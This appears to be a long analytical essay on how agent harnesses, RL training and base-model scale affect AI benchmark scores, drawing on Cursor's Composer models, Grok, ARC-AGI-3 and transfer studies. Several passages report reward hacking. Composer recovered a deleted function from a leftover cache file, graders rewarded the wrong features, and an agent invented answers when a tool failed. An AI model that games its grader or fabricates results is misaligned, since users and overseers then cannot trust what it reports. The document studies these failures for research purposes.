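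Different tools can create a gap too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three harnesses using Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels. One harness was a standard ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before carrying it out. The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder of the two levels, where Opus answered 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude attempts affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those attempts as failures cuts the gap to 14 points.

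Starace intended to give all three harnesses the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. These two harnesses multiplied Opus's odds of a correct answer by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct, so much of the 28-point gap may come from the tools rather than the division of labour. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes to save money. The gaps could be smaller under normal use, because a planner may add less to a model that already plans at length before it acts.

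Weak models depend on the harness more. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, built a harness for models small enough to run on a laptop and compared it with three open-source harnesses in 288 runs. Their harness scored 0.886 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for the others. With a model of about two billion parameters, it scored 0.821, and the best of the others scored 0.271. The small model usually failed by stopping early. In 53 of its 54 runs in the other harnesses, it stopped within two minutes, although it had at least 90 minutes. Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and doesn't let the model finish until they do. Larger models usually do this without a reminder. Wang and Huang designed both the harness and the tasks, so their comparison probably favours Mingbird, but the failures they describe are easy to recognise.

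Harness effects also depend on the type of task. *MedicalHarness* compares five open-weight models, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, on 107 medical tasks in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. It runs every combination three times, for 8,025 rollouts in total. Roughly a quarter of the variance in scores comes from the choice of harness or from how well it suits a particular model, and no harness scores best for every model and task. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma 4 scored 49% in the ZeroClaw harness and 77% in Codex. On complex data workflows, it scored 0% or 1% in both of these harnesses and in two others, because the work was too hard for the model for any harness to help much. The harnesses also differed more in how often the model gave any answer than in how well it did on the questions it answered in all of them.

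Finally, tight limits on time or tokens favour efficient harnesses. METR's budgets were generous enough that quadrupling one made little difference. Terminal-Bench 2.0 limits the time for each task, and Guo and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex ran out of time on 20.7% of attempts in the Terminus 2 harness and 8.1% in Mux, which scored ten points higher. The 50-step limit in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may have widened its gaps in the same way.

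These studies agree more closely than their headline numbers appear to. When a strong model has adequate tools, a fair grader and plenty of time, choosing among competent harnesses seems to change its score by less than ten points. The larger gaps mostly involve a harness that lacks something the model needs or hinders it. A company with a badly matched harness could make a large one-time gain by replacing it.

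### Whether the gap has shrunk

Guo and colleagues collected SWE-bench Verified scores for several generations of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across six harnesses, a spread of 20 points. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6% across three harnesses, a spread of 4.4 points. This seems to show that better models depend less on the harness.

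Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves 73% of the tasks has less room to improve than one that solves 34%. A fairer measure is the share of failures that the best harness eliminates. Moving from the worst harness to the best eliminated 30% of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16% for the Opus models. By this measure, the effect roughly halved, while the spread in percentage points fell by nearly 80%.

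The comparison also mixes different models. The 73.2% is Opus 4's score, and the other two scores in that group belong to Opus 4.5, so the spread doesn't measure harnesses alone. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet group probably mixes versions too. Its lowest score, 33.6%, is labeled with the date of the original June 2024 version, while other entries used an upgraded version from October. The other five harnesses range from 49.0% to 53.6%. That 4.6-point spread is almost the same as the one for the Opus models, so the apparent decline depends largely on one old result.

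A better test is to compare the same two harnesses across several models. Guo and colleagues report scores for three Claude models in both mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines of Python, and a version of SWE-agent with extra tools. The last column shows the share of mini-SWE-agent failures that disappears in the other harness.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Gap in points | Failures eliminated |
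|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 | 17% |

The gap in points falls by nearly half, but the share of failures eliminated falls only slightly, from 22% to 17%, and that difference could be chance. The sources also used different reasoning settings, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, it suggests that a better harness helped Opus 4 about as much as it helped the weaker models, relative to the number of failures each had left to fix.

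In mini-SWE-agent, a plain harness, the score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 76.8% with Opus 4.5, released that November. Newer models eliminated half of the failures in nine months, while switching harnesses eliminated about a fifth. If the harness effect stayed this size, it would be useful to anyone choosing a harness, but it wouldn't contribute to growth.

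On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is harder, the gap between harnesses shows no clear decline, even in points. GPT-5 scores between 33.9% and 49.6% depending on the harness, a spread of 15.7 points. Among later models, the spread is 13.7 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, 18.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median spread is 13.6 points across the 20 models with scores in at least three harnesses. These figures compare the best harness with the worst, and models with more entries tend to have wider spreads, so a typical user would gain less by switching.

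The companies' own harnesses don't have a consistent advantage on this benchmark. Among the listed harnesses, Codex was the best for GPT-5, but Claude Code was the worst for Opus 4.6 and Gemini CLI the worst for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This agrees with METR's finding that commercial harnesses aren't necessarily better for unattended work.

Difficulty also seems to explain part of Starace's results. Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that harnesses would matter less to more capable models. On the easier GAIA questions, after excluding the faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst harness shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points respectively, so Opus, the most capable Claude model, gained the most from a better harness. GPT-5.5 varied by only 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder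 ones, so capability can't be the whole explanation either.

This is roughly what we would expect from the way errors accumulate. As models improve, harness effects should fade on a fixed set of tasks but not on longer or harder ones.

### The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games where the agent must work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the official test used no special harness or tools, only a short prompt telling the model to win the game and return an action.

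For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the agent used, then squares the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. One that takes five times as many scores 4%, and the test stops the agent at that point if it hasn't finished. A moderate improvement in efficiency, whether from the model or the harness, can therefore raise the score greatly.

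The foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at only three of the games, then tested the harnesses on others. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. This shows that the model had abilities the plain setup failed to bring out, but that the harness's strategies didn't carry over to every game.

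Later harnesses relied less on game-specific strategies and more on memory. In July, OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available on later turns, and the other summarised long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows the model solving all six levels of one game. No frontier model had got past the first level of that game in the official harness.

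ARC Prize now reports scores in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter in September, both at maximum reasoning effort. The best run, at slightly lower effort, reached 99.9%. The technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

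In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 100% with the adapter. The best official score in a plain setup had therefore risen by about 70 points in eight months, while the better harness added another 30 points in November.

Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra helps separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, according to TNW. If OpenAI's two settings would also triple that score, a better harness would have raised it to about 23%. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, so most of the improvement required the new model. But unlike on SWE-bench Verified, the better harness added more points to the stronger model, about 36 for Astra compared with an estimated 16 for Sol.

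However, the large gain in the Standard harness isn't evidence for base-model scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, RL and alignment, without separating their effects. RL could have taught the model to explore unfamiliar games and take useful notes, and a better base model could have made that training more effective. OpenAI hasn't published a version with only the improved RL or only the improved base model.

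Results from purpose-built systems are even harder to interpret. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the Standard harness, but Tufa Labs designed its system for this benchmark. Strands Agents reports that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from a listed 30.16% to 99.95%. That comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games, because the public games are easier than the private ones.

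### Whether to wait for the next model

Some people who evaluate agents argue that harness work is seldom worth the effort, because the next model will bring a larger gain within six months. They point out that METR worked hard to improve its own harnesses and still gained less from that work than from new models.

The available figures mostly suggest that harness gains are small compared with recent model progress. By the rough estimate in the case for pipeline design, Zhang and colleagues' full harness would let an agent complete tasks roughly 38% longer than their minimal harness would. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in models' time horizons at about tenfold a year, a pace that produces a 38% increase in less than two months. At METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, the same increase takes a little over three months.

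Results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 are similar. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model scored 18.8 points higher in Terminus 2 and 13.3 points higher in Codex. These gains over four months were about as large as the gain from moving a typical model from its worst harness to its best. GPT-5.2 scored 54.0% in Terminus 2, higher than GPT-5's best listed score of 49.6%. This comparison slightly understates the effect of harness work, because developers rarely test old models in the newest harnesses.

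But a company can improve its harness now, benefit for six months and still switch to the new model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the work and how much of it remains useful with the next model.

Some harness effects probably last. A permission check or a connection to a company's database is useful whatever the model, and the harness that Lin and colleagues produced by automated search also helped models from other companies. Detailed instructions seem to lose their value sooner. CORE-Agent scored nine points higher than Claude Code with Opus 4.1 but 36 points lower with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months later.

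That example also supports the main reply to the argument for waiting, which is that each new model creates new opportunities to improve the harness. Moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 while keeping CORE-Agent lowered the score on CORE-Bench Hard from 51% to 42%, and so did switching to Claude Code while keeping Opus 4.1. Making both changes raised the score from 51% to 78%, so waiting for the new model would have helped on this benchmark only if the harness changed too.

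The HAL team concludes from this that companies building on other developers' models have to keep revising their harnesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI can train their models to suit their own harnesses. If so, much harness work has to be repeated to get the full benefit from new models, and the companies that control the models can do it more cheaply.

Some ideas also move from the harness into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Outside researchers first got GPT-3 to do this through prompting, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from today's harnesses will follow the same path. As that happens, comparisons of harnesses will show smaller gaps, even though the ideas still help.

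This shift doesn't affect the frozen-base test, which counts harnesses and post-training together. A shrinking harness effect would be bad for companies that sell harnesses, but it wouldn't refute the thesis. Opus 4.1's poor result in Claude Code is a more serious problem, because it suggests that a newer harness may do little for an older model. How serious depends on why Opus 4.5 did so much better. If making use of Claude Code required a stronger base model, the result counts against the thesis. But if Anthropic achieved the improvement by training Opus 4.5 in that harness, the same training might have worked on the old base.

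## How much does environment training add to the same base model?

The obvious test is to train one base model further and compare the scores. Few labs publish enough data for this comparison. Cursor comes closest because it built its Composer coding models on two base models and trained each base more than once.

Cursor trained Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with more than 20 times as much RL. For Composer 2, it switched to a different base model, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5. The table gives scores from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, with every model running in Cursor's harness.

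| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. The requests are short and vague, with a median length of 390 characters. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual.

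Composer 1.5 scored 6 to 9 points higher than Composer 1 after a 20-fold increase in RL. That is a little more than four doublings, so each doubling added about two points or less. This is the only upgrade in the Composer line for which Cursor describes a change to RL and no change to pretraining. The gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 was larger, but Cursor changed much more between those versions.

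### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor compared several open models before choosing Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token. Cursor tested how much the models knew about programming libraries, how well they could reconstruct a file after dozens of edits, and how well they predicted its private code.

Training then had two phases. In the first, Cursor continued pretraining on data that was mostly code. It used most of the computing power on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 256,000 and finished with a short round of imitation training on coding tasks.

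In the second phase, the model attempted coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions. Cursor ran a duplicate of its product's backend so that tools such as code search behaved as they do for customers. It never reused a task later in the run and favoured harder tasks as training went on.

Cursor omitted the common formula's step of dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, the scores differ only slightly, and dividing by their small standard deviation would turn those differences into large updates.

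RL also trained Composer to write the summaries that replace a long history, which are part of the harness. Cursor applies the final score to these summaries as well as to the actions, so summaries that lose an important detail become less likely. This led to fewer errors than asking a model for a summary with a fixed prompt, and it used far fewer tokens. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes this approach as a rejection of the choice between better models and better harnesses. Nobody can therefore credit the gain from better summaries to the model or the harness alone.

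Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort from the score:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}.$$

Here $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. The slope is $(1+kx)^{-q}$, which falls as $x$ grows, so an extra tool call adds more to the penalty in a short rollout than in a long one. The model learned to be quick on easy requests, for example by making several tool calls at once.

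Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, but this overstates what environment training adds to a base model in general. CursorBench resembles Composer's training tasks, and Kimi was run in an unfamiliar harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot reports 73.0%, barely below Composer 2's 73.7%. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still leads Moonshot's figure of 50.8% for Kimi by 11 points.

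The comparison understates the effect of RL in one respect. A model with only pretraining couldn't score 73% on SWE-bench Multilingual, so the Kimi K2.5 in the table already includes Moonshot's own post-training. Cursor added the 25 points on top of that.

The technical report gives no benchmark score for the model between the two phases, so the gain could have come mostly from the extra pretraining, mostly from RL, or from both.

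A smaller experiment gives some evidence that the extra pretraining mattered. Cursor took Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and continued its pretraining with small, medium and large amounts of computing power. All three versions then went through the same short round of imitation and RL run. The versions that predicted Cursor's code better after imitation (those with lower loss) also earned higher RL scores. Rush sums up the result in *A technical report on Composer 2* by saying that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent.

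This is evidence that the base model matters, but not that its size does, since all three versions had the same number of parameters. The result also comes from one small model, measured after a fixed number of RL steps, so a version with a head start would be ahead at that point even if the others could catch up later.

### What changed for Composer 2.5

Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from the same open Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. On a newer version of CursorBench, Cursor reports scores of 31.9% for Kimi K2.5, 52.2% for Composer 2 and 63.2% for Composer 2.5. The first round of work multiplied the odds of success by about 2.3 and the second by about 1.6, so together they nearly quadrupled the odds.

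By that point the model was solving most of its training tasks, so Cursor needed harder ones. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. This led to some inventive reward hacking. Composer once found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

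Cursor also addressed a weakness of RL on long tasks, where one score covers hundreds of actions. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error, and goes on to finish the job, the final score hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the mistake and records how it changes the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to match those probabilities without the hint.

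Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Cursor probably repeated or extended continued pretraining too, since the same announcement describes a new optimiser for that stage. But the network stayed the same size, so a larger base model can't explain the gain.

At 63.2%, Composer 2.5 was level with much more expensive models. Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort scored 64.8% and cost $11.02 per task, compared with $0.55 for Composer 2.5. But when Cursor added problems on following instructions and using advanced tools, Composer 2.5 fell by 7 points to 56.1%, while Opus 4.8 at its highest effort fell by less than 2. Some of Composer 2.5's earlier strength was apparently specific to the older mix of tasks.

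### The larger model that Cursor trained next

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computing power. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* describes the larger model as comparable in size to Opus and GPT and meant for more than coding. The model was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which the two companies trained together and released on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

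Comparing Grok 4.5 with Composer 2.5 is close to a direct test of scale against further training. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5 scores 66.7% at high effort on the version of CursorBench with the added problems, compared with 56.1% for Composer 2.5. Grok 4.5's odds of success are about 1.6 times those of Composer 2.5, the same ratio as between Composer 2.5 and Composer 2. A new model with ten times the computing power gained about as much on this benchmark as another round of training on the old base, and it cost more than three times as much per task.

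This comparison is contaminated, though. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, and some CursorBench tasks come from that codebase. The true gain is probably smaller, but Cursor doesn't know by how much.

The two models differ in much more than size. Composer 2.5 is a coding specialist, while Cursor trained the larger Grok 4.5 on a broader mix that included science, research papers and office work. A coding specialist of Grok 4.5's size would probably have scored higher on code. Grok 4.5 also had new RL environments and trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users.

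The next two Grok models provide another comparison. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places Grok 4.6 in the same family as 4.5, with about 1.5 trillion parameters. Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). The table shows their scores at high effort on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks.

| Step | Change before RL | Change to RL | DeepSWE score |
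|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | Longer supplemental training and new examples to imitate | Wide range of tasks, including specialised engineering | 54.0% to 65.9% |
| Grok 4.6 to 4.7 | New, larger base model | Longer run on harder tasks | 65.2% to 71.0% |

(SpaceXAI's two pages give slightly different scores for Grok 4.6.)

Here, the step without a larger base gained twice as many points as the step with one. The models came out about five or six weeks apart, so the time between releases doesn't explain the difference. On command-line tasks, the step with the larger base gained more. Grok 4.6 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 from 15.7% to 26.0%, while Grok 4.7 raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 20.3% to 38.0%, a larger gain in both points and percentage terms. But SpaceXAI ran Grok 4.7 at extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Grok 4.6 at high effort.

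Differences in effort settings can account for much of the measured gain between two models. On EEBench, a test of circuit design, SpaceXAI's announcement reports 53% for Grok 4.6 and 64% for Grok 4.7. But Grok 4.6 reached 60% at extra-high effort, according to its model card, so the gain at equal effort is 4 points rather than 11.

The gain from the Grok 4.6 step can't be credited to RL alone either. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* says that longer supplemental training gave the imitation and RL stages that followed a stronger foundation. If supplemental training counts as part of the base, none of these steps after Composer 1.5 held the base fixed, but if it counts as post-training, labs have achieved large gains on a fixed base several times within a year. The second way of counting is more useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a new pretraining run, because its alternative is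 to continue training an existing network.

### OpenAI's long use of one base

OpenAI appears to have kept the same base model the longest, using the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. This account comes from Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not from OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence than Cursor's account of its own models.

If o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, the gains from further training were large in some areas. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

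However, the base probably changed between these models. OpenAI's documentation lists knowledge cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o, June 2024 for o3, and September 2024 for GPT-5. If the three share a base, OpenAI must have continued training it on newer text, much as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. OpenAI could have improved the mix of code and mathematics at the same time.

OpenAI also pretrained other models during this period, including GPT-4.5, which had a new and larger base, but it didn't build its main line of reasoning models on that base. By GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was again crediting pretraining for part of the improvement, which suggests a new base, though it hasn't described one. OpenAI's record therefore shows that a lab can make rapid progress for a year and a half without a larger base, but we can't tell from it whether the same base could have supported the progress that followed.

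### Better answers or longer reasoning

A model can improve by giving better answers at the same length, or by using more tokens to reach an answer. The distinction matters for productivity because training is a one-time cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every run.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the gains from RL have come from longer reasoning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compares two charts that OpenAI published for o1. Increasing RL compute 100-fold raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the trained model think 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. The second gain is twice the first in log-odds, so RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match it. Epoch AI attributes more of the gains to better training, and estimates that they split roughly evenly between better answers and longer ones.

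Composer 1.5's results give some support to Ord's view that RL is expensive to scale. On o1's curve, 20 times more RL would multiply the odds of success by about 2.4. For Composer 1.5, the same increase multiplied them by only 1.3 to 1.5 on its three benchmarks, though the two models were tested on different tasks.

Still, this split depends on which factor we count first, as does the split between base models and everything else. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems with short answers and 25% with long ones. After RL, it solves 30% with short answers and 70% with long ones. If we count training first, it adds 10 points and the extra length adds 40. If we count length first, it adds 5 points and training adds 45. Before RL, the model gained little from longer answers, so most of the gain required both. Ord's split is a good guide to what the gain will cost to use, but not to how much of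 it would have happened without RL.

Cursor's figures suggest that coding agents depend less on extra tokens than o1 did in mathematics. Composer 2.5 used 15,152 tokens per task, 7% more than Composer 2, and scored 11 points higher. Almost all of that gain came at equal token use. The earlier step from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 raised token use by 50% and the score by 20 points.

Other models' effort settings give a rough estimate of how much using 50% more tokens raises scores. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 gained 3.4 points when moving from medium to high effort, which used 47% more tokens, and Opus 4.8 gained 3.7 points from a similar increase. At GPT-5.5's lowest settings, where extra thinking helps most, 50% more tokens would add about 7 points. Using more tokens therefore explains perhaps a fifth to a third of Composer 2's lead over Kimi. Cursor's effort penalty probably helped keep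 this share low, because it gave the model an incentive to improve without simply writing more.

Ord's critics also reply that reasoning at run time can become training data. After a model solves a hard problem through a long search, the lab can train a later model on the solution so that it finds the answer sooner. Cursor and SpaceXAI did something similar when they trained Grok 4.6 to imitate examples generated by Grok 4.5. The hints used for Composer 2.5 likewise move information from the model's input into its weights.

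Training the next model on its predecessor's solutions can turn a recurring cost into a one-time cost, but only for problems like the ones the lab has already paid to solve. It works best when a program can check the solutions, because otherwise the next model may learn its predecessor's mistakes.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. One view is that a base model can already solve the tasks in question occasionally, and RL makes the successful approach more common. If that were all RL could do, the base model would limit what any amount of environment training could achieve.

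The usual test compares *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Suppose a base model solves task A 30% of the time and task B 10% of the time, for an average pass@1 of 20%. With 20 attempts at each task, it almost always solves A at least once and has an 88% chance of solving B at least once, so its average pass@20 is about 94%. After RL, the model solves A 90% of the time but no longer uses the approach that worked on B, so it never solves B. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, while its pass@20 has fallen to 50%. If RL had instead raised the success rate on B to 30%, both measures would have risen.

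In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that the models they tested did better than their base models after reinforcement learning (RL) when both had few attempts at a problem, but worse when both had many. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions the base models could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

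Cursor saw the second pattern when it trained Composer 2 with RL. Both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. In its technical report, Cursor takes this as a sign that RL expanded the range of correct solutions the model could reach, rather than only reweighting the ones it could already reach.

The scores support the first part of that claim better than the second. Suppose RL raises a model's chance of solving a task from 1% to 10%. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 15% to 81%. The model could already solve the task before RL, and a test with 1,000 attempts would have revealed that, but the higher score at 16 attempts makes the ability look new. A rising pass@k shows that RL didn't make the model more reliable on some tasks by narrowing the range it can solve, at least up to that $k$, but it can't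 show that a solution was absent from the base model.

A high pass@k can overstate a base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and RL looks better on that measure. Lucky guesses are a smaller problem in programming, where a patch has to pass real tests.

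Experiments from June 2026 applied RL to intermediate pretraining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before pretraining is complete. Both pass@1 and pass@k improved, which is evidence that RL doesn't always narrow what a model can do. The results are less informative about frontier models, because a partly pretrained model has more left to learn than one that has completed pretraining and several rounds of post-training.

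For agents, reliability is hard to separate from ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any failed step ruins the whole task. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will succeed about once in five billion attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises that 80% to 99%, the model will succeed 37% of the time. RL would then have enabled the model to do a task it effectively couldn't do before, without teaching it any new kind of step.

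## Does environment training carry over to real work?

Composer improved on coding tasks much like the ones it trained on. How much such training matters beyond coding depends on whether the gains carry over to other kinds of tasks. If they do, a limited set of environments could improve agents at jobs that nobody has simulated. Otherwise, every occupation needs its own environments, and agents improve only as fast as people can build those environments.

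Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of office work and each needs 5,000 training tasks. At $2,000 per task, covering them all would cost $10 billion, and experts would have to write and check five million tasks. If training on one kind of work also covered nine similar kinds, the cost would fall to $1 billion, about what Anthropic had discussed spending in one year.

### What an agent can learn instead of the job

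Surge AI, which sells training environments, warns that an agent can exploit features of its environment without getting better at the underlying work. The agent may learn only to use one set of tools, satisfy one grader or follow one task template.

Researchers can measure how much a model depends on the tools and the rest of the harness by changing the harness while keeping the tasks the same. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model in one harness, where it then scored 59.8%. Its average score across 18 variants with different prompts, tool names or ways of handling the history rose from 34.8% before training to 48.1% after, and its score in Claude Code rose from 37.6% to 46.0%, so some of the skill carried over. Training the same model across 18 other harnesses raised its scores to 58.6%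 in the variants and 49.6% in Claude Code, and lowered its score in the original harness by only 0.2 points.

Training a model in the same harness it will be deployed in, as Cursor does, avoids much of this problem, but a lab whose customers use many harnesses has to train its models in a variety of them.

Training on task templates can produce worse habits. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple map lookups and calculations, then tested it under changed conditions. After RL, the model coped fairly well with renamed tools, but its accuracy fell steeply when the tools had to run in the opposite order, even though the documentation stated the new order. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the model often recognised the failure and then invented an answer. Every training task had a solution, so the model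 had never been rewarded for giving up.

The usual check for overfitting is to test on tasks kept out of training. It can't detect these failures, because the held-out tasks use the same tools, grader and templates as the training tasks. Suppose the newest spreadsheet has the right figures in 90% of a simulated office's tasks, but only 30% of the time in real offices. An agent that always uses the newest spreadsheet could score 90% on both the training and held-out tasks, but only 30% in real offices.

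### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is the extreme case, because an agent that has learned only to satisfy the grader has nothing useful to carry over.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". Graders rarely meet this standard on the first attempt, so builders have to keep looking for loopholes and closing them.

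A grader can also reward the wrong thing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an environment for drawing a pelican on a bicycle, in which the grader's structural checks rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model hadn't learned to draw the bird. In a painting project, the scoring system returned zero whenever it timed out, so technical faults counted as bad paintings until the developer excluded those attempts from training.

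Even a grader that is hard to fool doesn't guarantee that training will carry over to other tasks. Mathematical answers are easy to check, but one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks transfer less well to other abilities. In the experiments in *Breaking Barriers* (2025), the model kept improving at mathematics as RL on mathematics continued, while its scores in other domains fell further below their starting point.

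### Training in one environment and testing in others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, January 2026), a study from Meta, tested which environments produce the best transfer. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were household chores described in text (ALFWorld), an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a science laboratory (SciWorld). The table gives success rates in percent for a model that had first imitated examples from every environment except Sokoban.

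| RL training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

The model improved greatly in whichever environment it trained in (bold), but all twelve of its scores in the other environments fell. Training in ALFWorld lowered scores there by an average of 6.7 points, compared with 3.7 for Sokoban and 2.2 for SciWorld.

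Training on an abstract box puzzle did less damage than training on simulated housework, so realism doesn't explain the differences. Liu and colleagues suggest that the better environments give the agent more information at each step and require longer plans. Four environments are too few to establish this, but the researchers tested the effect of more information by adding irrelevant text to what the agent saw, such as a description of a monitor showing a shopping page. Compared with ordinary training in the same environment, this raised success rates elsewhere by 6% to 33%. The extra text mostly limited the damage, since eight of the nine scores were still below their starting level.

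Written reasoning also helped preserve skills. When the researchers turned it off, the model trained on household chores solved 1% of the shopping tasks instead of 30.5%.

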